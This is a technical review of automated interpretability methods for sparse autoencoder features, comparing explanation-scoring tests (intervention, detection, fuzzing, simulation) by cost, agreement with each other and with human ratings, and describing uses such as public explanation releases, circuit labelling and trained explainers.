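On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's explanations had an average output score of 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The difference was largest in layer 0 (63.7% versus 10.8%) and smallest in layer 24 (73.3% versus 46.1%). Much of the gain seems to come from revision, since across a larger set of 250 features, DAFI's first attempts averaged 32.5% and its final versions 69.5%. DAFI's agent revises its explanations using the same score used to compare the two methods, while TokenChange gets a single attempt. DAFI also uses about 157 times as many tokens per feature, though that total covers all three explanations.

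A second judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions on the output score, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the original judge. Of the 215 features with good explanations of both their trigger and their effect, 70.7% had a trigger and an effect that differed in meaning. For example, one feature fires on text about tourism and promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". An explanation of the trigger would therefore often be a poor basis for predicting what happens when someone turns the feature up.

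### Amplified text, short continuations and a small scorer

Fixing the KL divergence makes interventions comparable, but a feature may reach the target only at a strength it never has in ordinary text, and its effect at that strength may differ from its usual one. When Liu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, text quality declined once the added amount exceeded twice the reference activation, and at three times or more the text was mostly repetition. The stronger settings, which best separate trained features from random ones, are therefore also the most likely to produce unnatural text.

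The score also doesn't measure side effects, which matter as much as a correct explanation to anyone choosing features to steer with. If turning up the reputation feature made the model write more about reputation but get its facts wrong, *S* could still be high. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict such problems from statistics that take little compute, including how often a feature fires along with others.

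Eight tokens are enough to show that a feature promotes certain words, but rarely enough to show a change in an argument's structure or a story's plot. The explainer is given even less, only the changes in the next token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model generate up to 25 tokens, which gives gradual effects more room to appear.

Using an 8B model as both explainer and scorer reduces the compute the test needs but may lower the scores. If the scorer doesn't connect "good name" with "reputation", a correct explanation gets no credit for that continuation. An 8B explainer also wrote worse ordinary explanations than a 70B model did. Some features with low intervention scores may therefore have clear effects that the small model failed to name or recognise.

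A larger model won't help if a feature's effect changes from one context to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in the output. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features involved in factual recall, such as which country a city is in, often had a few typical effects. Features involved in copying words or following rules given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

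The scattered effects can still matter a lot. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of random words, and the model has to give the label for the group that appears in the question. Removing nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The correct label differs between prompts, so a feature that helps retrieve it may promote a different token each time. The explainer would have to infer from ten unrelated lists of tokens that they have retrieval in common, and the scorer would then have to recognise retrieval in an eight-token continuation.

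## What each score costs, and how far it agrees with simulation and with people

Paulo and colleagues priced their tests for a job of 100,000 features with 100 examples each, at 2024 prices. Embedding scoring comes to about 50 dollars. The tests that need a large language model cost more:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B (dollars) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 588 | about 5,100 |
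| Fuzzing | 676 | about 5,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3,600 | not available |
| Simulation, token by token | 18,700 | about 192,000 |

The Claude column scales up estimates from EleutherAI's blog post, which gives a single price for detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues used 200 examples per feature for their detection and fuzzing scores, half of them non-activating, so scores like theirs would cost twice as much.

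### Two ways to simulate

OpenAI's simulation program predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. In the all-at-once version, the prompt lists every token of an example, each followed by the word "unknown". At each "unknown", the program reads the probability the scorer assigns to each number and predicts the average of the numbers, weighted by those probabilities. If the scorer gives 0 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 10 a probability of 0.3, the predicted activation is 7. One pass through the prompt covers all the tokens, and the scorer doesn't generate any text.

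All-at-once simulation, like surprisal scoring, needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which the leading closed models don't provide. Those models have to write the activations instead, either by answering a separate prompt for every token or by copying the text with a number after each token. With Llama, which can run both the all-at-once and token-by-token versions, the token-by-token version costs about five times as much. Since August 2025, delphi has used the all-at-once version by default for models that run locally.

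How much the newer tests save depends on which kind of simulation they replace. Fuzzing is 28 times cheaper than token-by-token simulation, but only about 5 times cheaper than all-at-once simulation. Running both fuzzing and detection, as Paulo and colleagues recommend, costs 1,264 dollars, about a third of the price of all-at-once simulation. That saving is useful, but someone with an open scorer could still afford simulation.

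By EleutherAI's count, testing five examples with detection or fuzzing takes 778 prompt tokens and 12 output tokens, while simulation takes 24,075 prompt tokens and 1,598 output tokens. Of the 778 prompt tokens, 725 are the same for every feature, so caching the scorer's computation on them can avoid reprocessing most of the prompt.

EleutherAI also timed the tests on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card running a compressed Llama 3 70B. Scoring five examples took 4.3 seconds with detection or fuzzing and 73.9 seconds with simulation, though part of the difference came from a tool that forced the simulator to format its answers as valid JSON. At those speeds, the 100,000-feature job would take 99 days with detection or fuzzing and 4.7 years with simulation.

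### Why the published prices differ

According to the blog post, interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The Llama total works out to less than 0.1 cents per feature, whereas in the paper fuzzing alone costs about 0.7 cents per feature.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the number of examples. The blog's prices are for testing each feature on five examples. With Claude, it lists $3,400 per million features for writing explanations and $2,540 for one such test. For 1.5 million features, the total is $8,910, close to the $8,500 in the summary. Five examples are far too few for a usable score, and EleutherAI used 70 per test in its own experiments in the same post.

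The roughly 150-fold gap between 1,300 and 200,000 dollars also appears to combine two savings, one from a cheaper scoring method and one from a cheaper model. At the blog's Claude prices, writing explanations for 1.5 million features and simulating five examples per feature would cost about 149,000 dollars. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, the same work would cost about 7,300 dollars. With either model, replacing simulation with detection or fuzzing cuts the total cost by a factor of about 17.

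The paper also gives a figure of 200 dollars per million features for writing the explanations alone, which looks too low. The forty 32-token examples for each feature total 1,280 tokens. The paper's scoring costs imply a Llama price of about 0.34 dollars per million input tokens, so the examples alone would cost 435 dollars per million features. The instructions and the lists of activation strengths would add to that.

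For 1.5 million features, with 100 test examples each and Llama's 2024 prices throughout, the paper's rates give these totals:

| Step | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Writing the explanations | 300 (probably more) |
| Detection | 8,820 |
| Fuzzing | 10,140 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 54,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 280,500 |

Even if writing the explanations costs three times what Paulo and colleagues estimated, testing them remains by far the larger expense.

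### Prices since 2024

Language models have become much cheaper since then. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

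Prices for models of the same rank have moved much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 3 dollars per million input tokens in 2024, and Sonnet 5.5 costs 2 dollars, judging by Anthropic's current prices. Small models save more. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) lists Haiku 5.5 at 0.10 dollars per million input tokens and 0.50 dollars per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. With EleutherAI's token counts, scoring 100,000 features on Haiku 5.5 would cost about 170 dollars by detection or fuzzing and about 6,400 dollars by token-by-token simulation. Anthropic halves these prices for work submitted in batches.

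Simulation is still about 38 times as expensive as detection or fuzzing on the same closed model, because prices have fallen for both. But simulation now costs 6,400 dollars, roughly what detection cost with Claude in 2024. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to avoid simulation than it was when EleutherAI built the pipeline, and it matters more whether the cheaper tests give the same results as simulation.

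### How closely the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of Gemma features from four layers with all five text-based tests. The Spearman correlations were:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlations are all within 0.02 of these. An earlier version of the paper, which used 600 explanations, gives a slightly lower correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation. In the blog post, the average of a feature's detection and fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with its simulation score.

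The tests can be ordered as simulation, fuzzing, detection, embedding and surprisal, and the further apart two tests are in this order, the less they agree. In simulation the scorer has to find the right tokens, while in surprisal it's mostly enough to recognise the right kind of passage.

Detection's correlation of 0.44 with simulation seems to come entirely from what it shares with fuzzing. Among explanations with equal fuzzing scores, those that score higher on detection tend to score slightly lower on simulation (a partial correlation of about −0.2, calculated from the table). With detection held fixed instead, fuzzing and simulation still have a partial correlation of 0.70. Running detection as well as fuzzing therefore does little to help predict simulation scores.

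Some of the disagreement is the simulator's fault. For the same explanations, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, 0.29 with the 70B model and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On fuzzing, by contrast, Claude and Llama 70B had the same median. Simulation is the harder task, and a better model evidently makes fewer mistakes at it. Paulo and colleagues then recalculated the correlations on 100 features with each of the two larger simulators:

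| Correlation with simulation | Llama 3.1 70B as simulator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All four rose by 0.06 to 0.08, which suggests that Llama's errors had lowered the measured agreement. The four increases are not independent evidence, though, because they all rely on the same Claude simulations. The order of the tests stayed the same. Even with Claude, embedding and surprisal scores are poor predictors of how well an explanation would do in simulation.

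### A feature that fires inside web addresses

Fuzzing and simulation scores can diverge. For feature 281 of layer 8 in the 131k-feature Gemma SAE, the explanation scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It describes web addresses containing query parameters, the part after a question mark that requests specific data.

Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens within the address. The fuzzing scorer is given either a marked piece of a web address, which it accepts, or a marked piece of other text, which it rejects, so it never has to distinguish between parts of the same address. The simulator has to make that distinction, but the explanation doesn't specify which part activates the feature.

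A simple case gives almost the same simulation score. Suppose a 32-token example contains a web address of 20 tokens, and the feature fires at equal strength on two of them. A simulator that knows only that the feature concerns web addresses predicts the same activation on all 20. When both lists contain only zeros and one other value, the correlation depends only on the counts:

$$r = \frac{32 \times 2 - 20 \times 2}{\sqrt{2 \times 30 \times 20 \times 12}} = \frac{24}{120} = 0.20$$

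Both scores are right, because the explanation separates the feature's tokens from almost all other text but doesn't specify which tokens those are. It is good enough for someone looking for features related to web addresses, but it leaves out the important part for someone trying to work out what the feature contributes to the model's processing of an address.

### Whether simulation ignores inactive text

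Paulo and colleagues argue for the newer tests partly because simulation "focuses only on activating examples". But they also write that the standard practice, called top-and-random sampling, is to mix the most strongly activating text with randomly chosen text. These descriptions conflict, because a sparse feature is inactive on nearly all randomly chosen text.

The second is closer to what OpenAI did. According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), OpenAI reported scores on purely random text as well as top-and-random scores. The criticism applies better to Cunningham and colleagues' version for SAE features, because their random fragments had to include some variation in the feature's activation.

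Including inactive text in the test also affects the simulation score. In the example above, adding a second 32-token text that contains a web address but never activates the feature would lower the correlation from 0.20 to 0.14. Adding text without a web address would raise the correlation, because the simulator would correctly predict zeros there, but no amount of such text would raise it above 0.32.

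A better criticism is that simulation usually covers too little inactive text. Its five random 64-token fragments total 320 tokens, while detection's 100 non-activating examples total 3,200. Even 3,200 tokens usually don't include a word as rare as "stop", so detection has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

### Agreement with human ratings

Agreement with simulation would mean little if simulation were itself a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. EleutherAI doesn't treat it as a "ground-truth" score, and Paulo and colleagues compared all five tests with human ratings of 81 explanations. The ratings drew on 700 examples, about nine per explanation. The confidence intervals here are approximate, calculated from the number of explanations:

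| Test | Spearman correlation with human ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

Fuzzing agrees most with people, but with 81 explanations, its lead over simulation and detection could easily be due to chance. The gap between those three scores and the other two is more convincing. The study provides no evidence that people agree more with simulation than with a test that costs a fraction as much.

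Detection and simulation scores agree with people about equally well but correlate at only 0.44 with each other, so they probably capture different qualities that people value. Raters can like an explanation because it describes the right passages or because it picks out the right words.

Nine examples per explanation leave a lot of noise in the ratings, which lowers every correlation in the table. With so few examples, raters are also unlikely to notice when an explanation is too broad. If the inactive examples were random text, "the word 'stop'" would look right to a person for the same reason it passes detection. The ratings and the automatic scores could then agree because both are wrong in the same way.

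### What simulation adds

OpenAI itself used correlation as a cheaper stand-in for another test. Atkinson and Feucht describe its gold standard, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs. If the explanation is good, the model's output should barely change. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[D(\text{output with simulated activations},\ \text{normal output})]}{\mathbb{E}_x[D(\text{output with the mean activation},\ \text{normal output})]}$$

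where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. If simulated activations produce an average divergence of 0.02 and the neuron's mean activation produces 0.10, the score is 0.8. Ablation scoring is expensive, and OpenAI found that correlation tracked it reasonably well.

Fuzzing can't replace simulation in this test, because its scorer judges tokens that are already marked and never predicts an activation. The human explanations scored higher on simulation, so simulation may also measure something that fuzzing doesn't.

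Fuzzing is a reasonable replacement for simulation when ranking large numbers of explanations. It gives a fairly similar order, agrees with people at least as well, and costs much less. Detection is worth running because it measures something different from simulation, not because it is a cheaper substitute. Embedding and surprisal scores differ from simulation even more.

Simulation remains useful where the exact tokens or the strength of the activation matter, and with an open scorer it can be run on only some of the features. At 2024 prices, fuzzing 100,000 features and running all-at-once simulation on 5,000 of them would cost about 860 dollars. Comparing the two scores would show how often a feature with a high fuzzing score has a problem like that of feature 281.

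## What cheap explanations and scores made possible

### Millions of public explanations

With the October 2024 paper, Paulo and colleagues released explanations of SAE features from two models. For Gemma 2 9B, the explanations cover the residual-stream SAEs with 16k and 131k features and the 16k-feature SAEs trained on MLP outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, they cover residual-stream and MLP SAEs with 262k features each.

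Each Gemma set has one SAE for each of the model's 42 layers, which makes 6.9 million features in all. The pipeline doesn't explain features that fire fewer than 200 times. If that excludes 30% of the features in the larger SAEs and 10% in the smaller ones, about 5 million remain.

At 2024 rates, using Llama 3.1 70B to score 5 million explanations by fuzzing, with 100 examples each, would cost about $34,000. All-at-once simulation would cost about $180,000, and token-by-token simulation over $900,000. Writing the explanations would cost a few thousand dollars at most. The release depended on low prices, but also on Google having already trained the Gemma SAEs and made them public.

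People mostly find such explanations through Neuronpedia. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors, and ranks them by how closely their explanations match the query in meaning. Someone who wants to make a model write about reputation can search for that word, check each result's strongest examples and promoted tokens, and then try turning up one of the features. For EleutherAI's Llama SAEs, Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* offers the search but doesn't let users run their own text.

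Many of the explanations on Neuronpedia come from methods other than EleutherAI's. For example, one Gemma 2 9B feature has three explanations, all from OpenAI's method. A user requested two of them, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The site also offers EleutherAI's explainer under the name "eleuther_acts_top20", which suggests that it uses the 20 strongest examples rather than the broad sample that Paulo and colleagues found to work better.

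Anyone combining the released files with Neuronpedia's pages needs to check that both describe the same SAE, because Google published several SAEs of the same size for the same layer. These differ in how many features are active per token. For layer 9, Paulo and colleagues list a 16k-feature SAE with an average of 51 active features, while Neuronpedia's *9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* has an average of 100. For layer 0 with 131k features, the paper's SAE averages 30 and Neuronpedia's *0-GEMMASCOPE-RES-131K* averages 41. Feature 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to feature 500 in another, so a mismatch could easily attach an explanation to the wrong feature.

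### SAE features against neurons

Researchers had long argued that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. Paulo and colleagues tested this with the same explainer and scorer for both. Since sparsity alone might make a unit easier to explain, they also made the neurons sparse, counting only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. With 32, about as many neurons as Gemma SAE features are active at a time. The median scores were:

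| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131k features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16k features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE with 262k features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE with 262k features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
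| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Untrained SAE with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Llama's neurons score no higher than random directions, and Gemma's do a little better. A random explanation scores 0.51 on fuzzing. Gemma's top-32 neurons score 0.11 above that, while features from the 131k SAE score 0.25 above it. Making neurons sparser helps slightly but leaves most of the gap. The scores still overlap, with a quarter of the top-32 Gemma neurons scoring at least 0.70 and a quarter of the 131k SAE's features scoring 0.67 or less.

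The differences among SAEs are harder to interpret than the gap between SAEs and neurons, which is much larger. Llama's SAEs score higher than Gemma's, but they are also larger, and EleutherAI trained them on the same text collection it used for the test. The 131k Gemma SAE beats the 16k one by 0.03 on fuzzing, but that difference may depend on which non-activating text the test uses. More generally, Paulo and Belrose point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores of this kind mix how interpretable the features are with how well the pipeline explains and tests them.

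In the 131k Gemma SAEs, explanations score lowest in the earliest layers and about the same in all later ones. This is a little surprising, because EleutherAI had found many features in GPT-2's early layers that fire on particular tokens regardless of context, and those should be easy to explain.

Cheap scoring mattered less for these comparisons than for the public release. Detection and fuzzing together would cost about $100 with Llama for 500 features from each of the eight trained SAEs and neuron sets in the table, at 200 examples per feature. All-at-once simulation would cost about $290. EleutherAI has since also used its scores to compare SAEs with transcoders.

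### Do neighbouring layers have the same features?

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so SAEs trained on neighbouring layers should learn many of the same features. The October 2024 version of the paper uses explanations to check this for the 16k Gemma SAEs.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so the first step is to decide which features correspond. Paulo and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs in the way that maximizes the total similarity of their decoder directions. Suppose feature 1 in one layer has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with features A and B in the next, and feature 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the best match first would pair 1 with A and leave 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.6.

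An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector, and the program adds up the similarities between the explanations of paired features. It skips pairs in which either feature lacks an explanation. Explanations from neighbouring residual stream layers were more alike than those from neighbouring MLP SAEs. The decoder directions showed the same pattern.

The result is also a check on the explainer. The algorithm pairs features by their directions alone, so if the explainer's output were mostly noise, paired features wouldn't have similar explanations. But the algorithm has to pair every feature, including those with no real counterpart, so low similarity could mean that the layers differ or that the explanations are poor.

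Paulo and colleagues concluded that someone with a limited budget should train larger SAEs on some residual-stream layers rather than smaller ones on all of them. The comparison used up to 1.4 million explanations but no scores, so it was affordable because explanations were cheap to write.

### Labelling every feature in a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of its behaviour on some task. Samuel Marks and colleagues had developed a way to find circuits made of SAE features. One of their examples was a classifier built on a small Pythia model. It predicts people's professions from short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, relying partly on gender. In the July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI explained and scored every feature in the classifier's circuit.

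The explainer, Llama 3 70B with chain of thought, received each feature's activating examples and the tokens that the feature promotes. Early in the circuit, the examples were usually enough to explain features, such as those for pronouns and gendered names. Near the end, some features fired on many unrelated tokens. For one in layer 4, the explainer first described the active tokens as function words and punctuation with nothing in common. It then used the list of promoted tokens, which included "her", "she" and "herself", to change its explanation to pronouns for a female subject.

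In EleutherAI's general experiments, promoted tokens hadn't significantly improved the scores, but here they made otherwise empty explanations useful. Detection and fuzzing couldn't properly measure that improvement. Intervention scoring, which can, came out three months later.

### Replacing part of a model with its explanations

If explanations captured everything important about a layer's features, a reader could use them to predict the activations, and the model would run nearly as well on those predictions as on the real values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. OpenAI's ablation scoring had used the same idea for single neurons.

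They first trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the model's sixth layer. For an input *x*, it computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the 32 largest of the 32,768 feature activations and sets the others to zero. The term with *W*ₛₖᵢₚ is a direct linear path from input to output, which makes the imitation more accurate. EleutherAI's pipeline then wrote an explanation for every feature.

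The experiment replaces the first step, in which the transcoder computes its feature activations from *x*, with predictions from Llama 3 8B. For each feature, Llama receives the explanation and a passage of text, and rates from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token should activate the feature. As in OpenAI's simulator, the prediction is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. After a correction described below, TopK keeps the 32 largest predictions, the transcoder's decoder turns them into an output, and Pythia uses that output to predict the next token. Paulo and Belrose ran this on 10,000 passages, which took 327 million predictions.

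They compared the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia, saved during its training:

| Change to the sixth layer | Loss is similar to Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of training |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% of training |
| Transcoder with all features set to zero | about the same as the previous row |
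| Predicted activations without the correction | hardly any training |

Someone who ignored the explanations and always answered "inactive" would therefore have done about as well. Replacing only some of the features didn't change this. When Paulo and Belrose replaced the features with the best detection scores, the loss was close to the loss from zeroing the same share, and it was higher when they chose features at random. An SAE on the same layer's residual stream gave similar results, though they tested it on only 1,000 passages.

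#### Why good detection scores weren't enough

Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on any token, so even a small error rate on the inactive ones produces many false activations. Specificity is the share of inactive cases that a predictor gets right. If the predictor also finds all 32 active features, the numbers work out as follows:

| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are real | Balanced accuracy |
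|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 327 | 9% | 0.995 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% | 0.9995 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% | 0.99995 |

Paulo and Belrose measured an average specificity of about 80%. Detection can show that this is imperfect, but it can't distinguish the last three rows. With 100 non-activating examples, a scorer with 99% specificity makes one mistake on average and makes none more than a third of the time. An explanation could therefore get a perfect detection score and still be ten or a hundred times too permissive for this experiment.

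Detection is easier in other ways too. It only requires judging whether a feature is active somewhere in an example, while the rewriting experiment requires predicting how strongly it activates on a particular token. Detection also scores each explanation separately, whereas the transcoder's output combines the errors from thousands of features.

#### Correcting the predictions

Llama's raw predictions were far too high, which is why they damaged the model so badly. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of each feature's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of the feature's real activations.

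An average feature fires on one token in 1,024, or about 10 of 10,000 passages, so normalisation leaves the ten highest predictions above zero and sets the rest to zero. This removes nearly all the false activations, but also real ones that the simulator ranked too low. If the simulator gave equally high predictions to the ten real cases and 2,000 others, the ten remaining predictions would contain, on average, only 0.05 real activations. Llama's predictions were more informative than this, but Paulo and Belrose still found that they weren't specific enough without normalisation and missed too many real activations with it.

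Ten active passages per feature are also very few for estimating a distribution. When Paulo and Belrose used 1,000 passages, which contain about one active case for an average feature, the loss was much worse. When they matched the predictions to the real activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than one with the features set to zero. This shows that poor calibration caused part of the failure, though the comparison isn't fair because the matching uses information that explanations alone wouldn't provide. They expected that 100,000 passages would be enough to beat zeroing without this help, but that would have required 3.3 billion predictions, more than they could run.

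Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor results mainly to explanations that aren't specific enough. The simulator may also have contributed, because an 8B model is worse at interpreting explanations than the 70B model that Paulo and colleagues normally used for scoring. The experiment doesn't show how much a better simulator could have improved the results with the same explanations.

The simulation supports using the scores to rank explanations, because features with higher detection or fuzzing scores had higher specificity and recall. The absolute scores are much less informative. To make explanations more specific, Paulo and Belrose suggested showing pairs of very similar features to the explainer. Delphi's contrastive explainer has a related aim, though it compares texts rather than features.

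Tests like the rewriting experiment are unlikely to become routine because they require so many prompts. Detection with 200 examples per feature would take 1.3 million prompts for the whole transcoder, and the rewriting experiment took 250 times as many.

### Other researchers' use of the scores

Researchers outside EleutherAI mostly use the scores to check that a new kind of SAE is as interpretable as an ordinary one. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used them this way in *Group-SAE*. Because neighbouring layers are similar, they went further than the advice to skip some layers and trained one SAE for each group of similar layers. This cut training computation by 43% to 54% on three Pythia models.

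To test interpretability, they sampled 64 features from each SAE and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, to write and score the explanations. The explainer received ten activating and ten random examples. As long as the layers in a group were similar enough, detection and fuzzing scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs.

With 64 features per SAE, the test could detect only large differences between two individual SAEs. If scores vary between features as much as they did for Gemma, the difference between two SAEs' average scores has a margin of error of about 0.05. Averaging over layers reduces that margin. Ghilardi and colleagues could afford to sample features from many SAEs, but they say they kept the test small because annotating many features is expensive. They call labelling all of an SAE's features potentially unsustainable, even with automation.

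SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes an interpretability score that works much like detection. Some developers now routinely report the scores. The model card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, an SAE from July 2026 for one layer of Qwen3-8B, lists a detection score of 0.724 and a fuzzing score of 0.786 next to its reconstruction accuracy. Neuronpedia also hosts newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but a hosted model doesn't necessarily have scored explanations.

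Neuronpedia offers fuzzing as a service, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per explanation. The scorer samples at a temperature of 0.7, so the same explanation can get a different score if it is scored again. Neuronpedia's list of recent scores includes short explanations such as "Farming and agriculture" and a long one that describes word fragments "split across delimiters" as possible scanning errors. In the long one, the explainer evidently described the marks around the tokens instead of what the feature responds to.

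### Explainers trained on feedback

Paulo and colleagues had suggested that scores could also be used as feedback for training explainers. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, but its feedback comes from activations on newly written text, as in EleutherAI's early experiment with generated sentences, rather than from detection or fuzzing.

SAEExplainer takes a feature's direction as input instead of examples of text. It starts as the chat version of the subject model. The prompt contains a placeholder token. After the model's second layer, the program scales the feature's direction to the length of the activations at that token's position and adds it to them. The model then writes an explanation.

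Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote using OpenAI's method. It then writes several explanations of each new feature, and another language model writes short texts to fit each one. Each explanation's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training makes the best explanation more likely and a clearly worse one less likely. He and colleagues ran this second stage twice.

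The table gives generative accuracy, a measure of how reliably texts written from an explanation trigger the feature, for the first of the two layers they tested in each model:

| Explainer | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
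| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

SAEExplainer scores higher on generative accuracy than the explanations it learned from, and higher than two much stronger models that read examples. For one Llama feature, the first stage produced the explanation "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After the second stage, the explanation mentioned the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, as well as cancelled ones, and all of the texts written from it activated the feature. But generative accuracy is close to the reward used in training, so it favours SAEExplainer. On a separate test of how well explanations describe activating text, GPT-5 and Claude were slightly ahead in one of the six layers.

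The reward penalises explanations that are too broad but does little against those that are too narrow. Detection with random text has the opposite weakness. For the "stop" feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" could lead to texts about bus stops and get no reward. But "'stop' after 'don't'" would get as much reward as the correct explanation, because one strongly activating text is enough.

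It may also favour explanations that help in writing text with extreme activations. SAEExplainer's explanation of a feature related to the Dart programming language listed several specific code terms. A text that used them all in one sentence reached an activation of 136, compared with a maximum of 81 in Neuronpedia's records for that feature.

In a separate comparison of 2,000 Llama features, He and colleagues measured how similar the explanations of unrelated features are. The average similarity was 0.475 for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 0.383 for SAEExplainer's. Vague wording, such as "technical terms related to" a field, makes different features look alike, and could also have inflated the similarity between layers in the October 2024 comparison.

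Trained explainers need many existing explanations to learn from, and cheap language models now provide them, whichever explanation method those models use. *SAEVerbalizer Data* (Meng, 2026) also uses Neuronpedia's explanations as the reference answers for a trained explainer, in this case for a 262k-feature SAE on Gemma 3 27B. Errors in those explanations count as correct answers unless a second stage like SAEExplainer's tests the explanations against the subject model.

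## How the choice of test examples shapes the score

Detection and fuzzing tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that most features are active in less than 0.1% of ordinary text. An explanation with good balanced accuracy can therefore have very low precision in ordinary text, as in the worked example for detection.

If a share π of all examples activate the feature, and the scorer accepts a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

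$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the feature fires in one example in 1,000, and the scorer accepts 76% of the activating examples and 24% of the others. The scorer's balanced accuracy is 0.76, the same as the median fuzzing score in Paulo and colleagues' paper, but its precision is only about 0.3%. To reach a precision of one half, it could wrongly accept only about 0.08% of non-activating examples (*f*), or one in 1,300. A test with 100 non-activating examples is far too small to confirm such a low rate. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, *f* could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would make the precision about 2.5%.

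A test in natural proportions would need 99,900 non-activating examples for every 100 activating ones, or 20,000 prompts per explanation instead of 40. Using equal groups is a reasonable way to save prompts when comparing explanations. But an explanation's balanced accuracy is not the probability that a passage fitting the explanation activates the feature.

### Harder non-activating examples

Random non-activating examples are also easy to reject, because they seldom contain the word that an explanation names, as the "stop" feature showed.

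Paulo and colleagues suggest taking non-activating examples from similar features instead. Larger SAEs tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, whose decoder directions are often close together. For example, a feature that fires on bus stops might be near the "stop" feature. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is wrong about text that activates this neighbour but not the feature itself. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many explanations couldn't distinguish between very similar features, but they didn't build this test.

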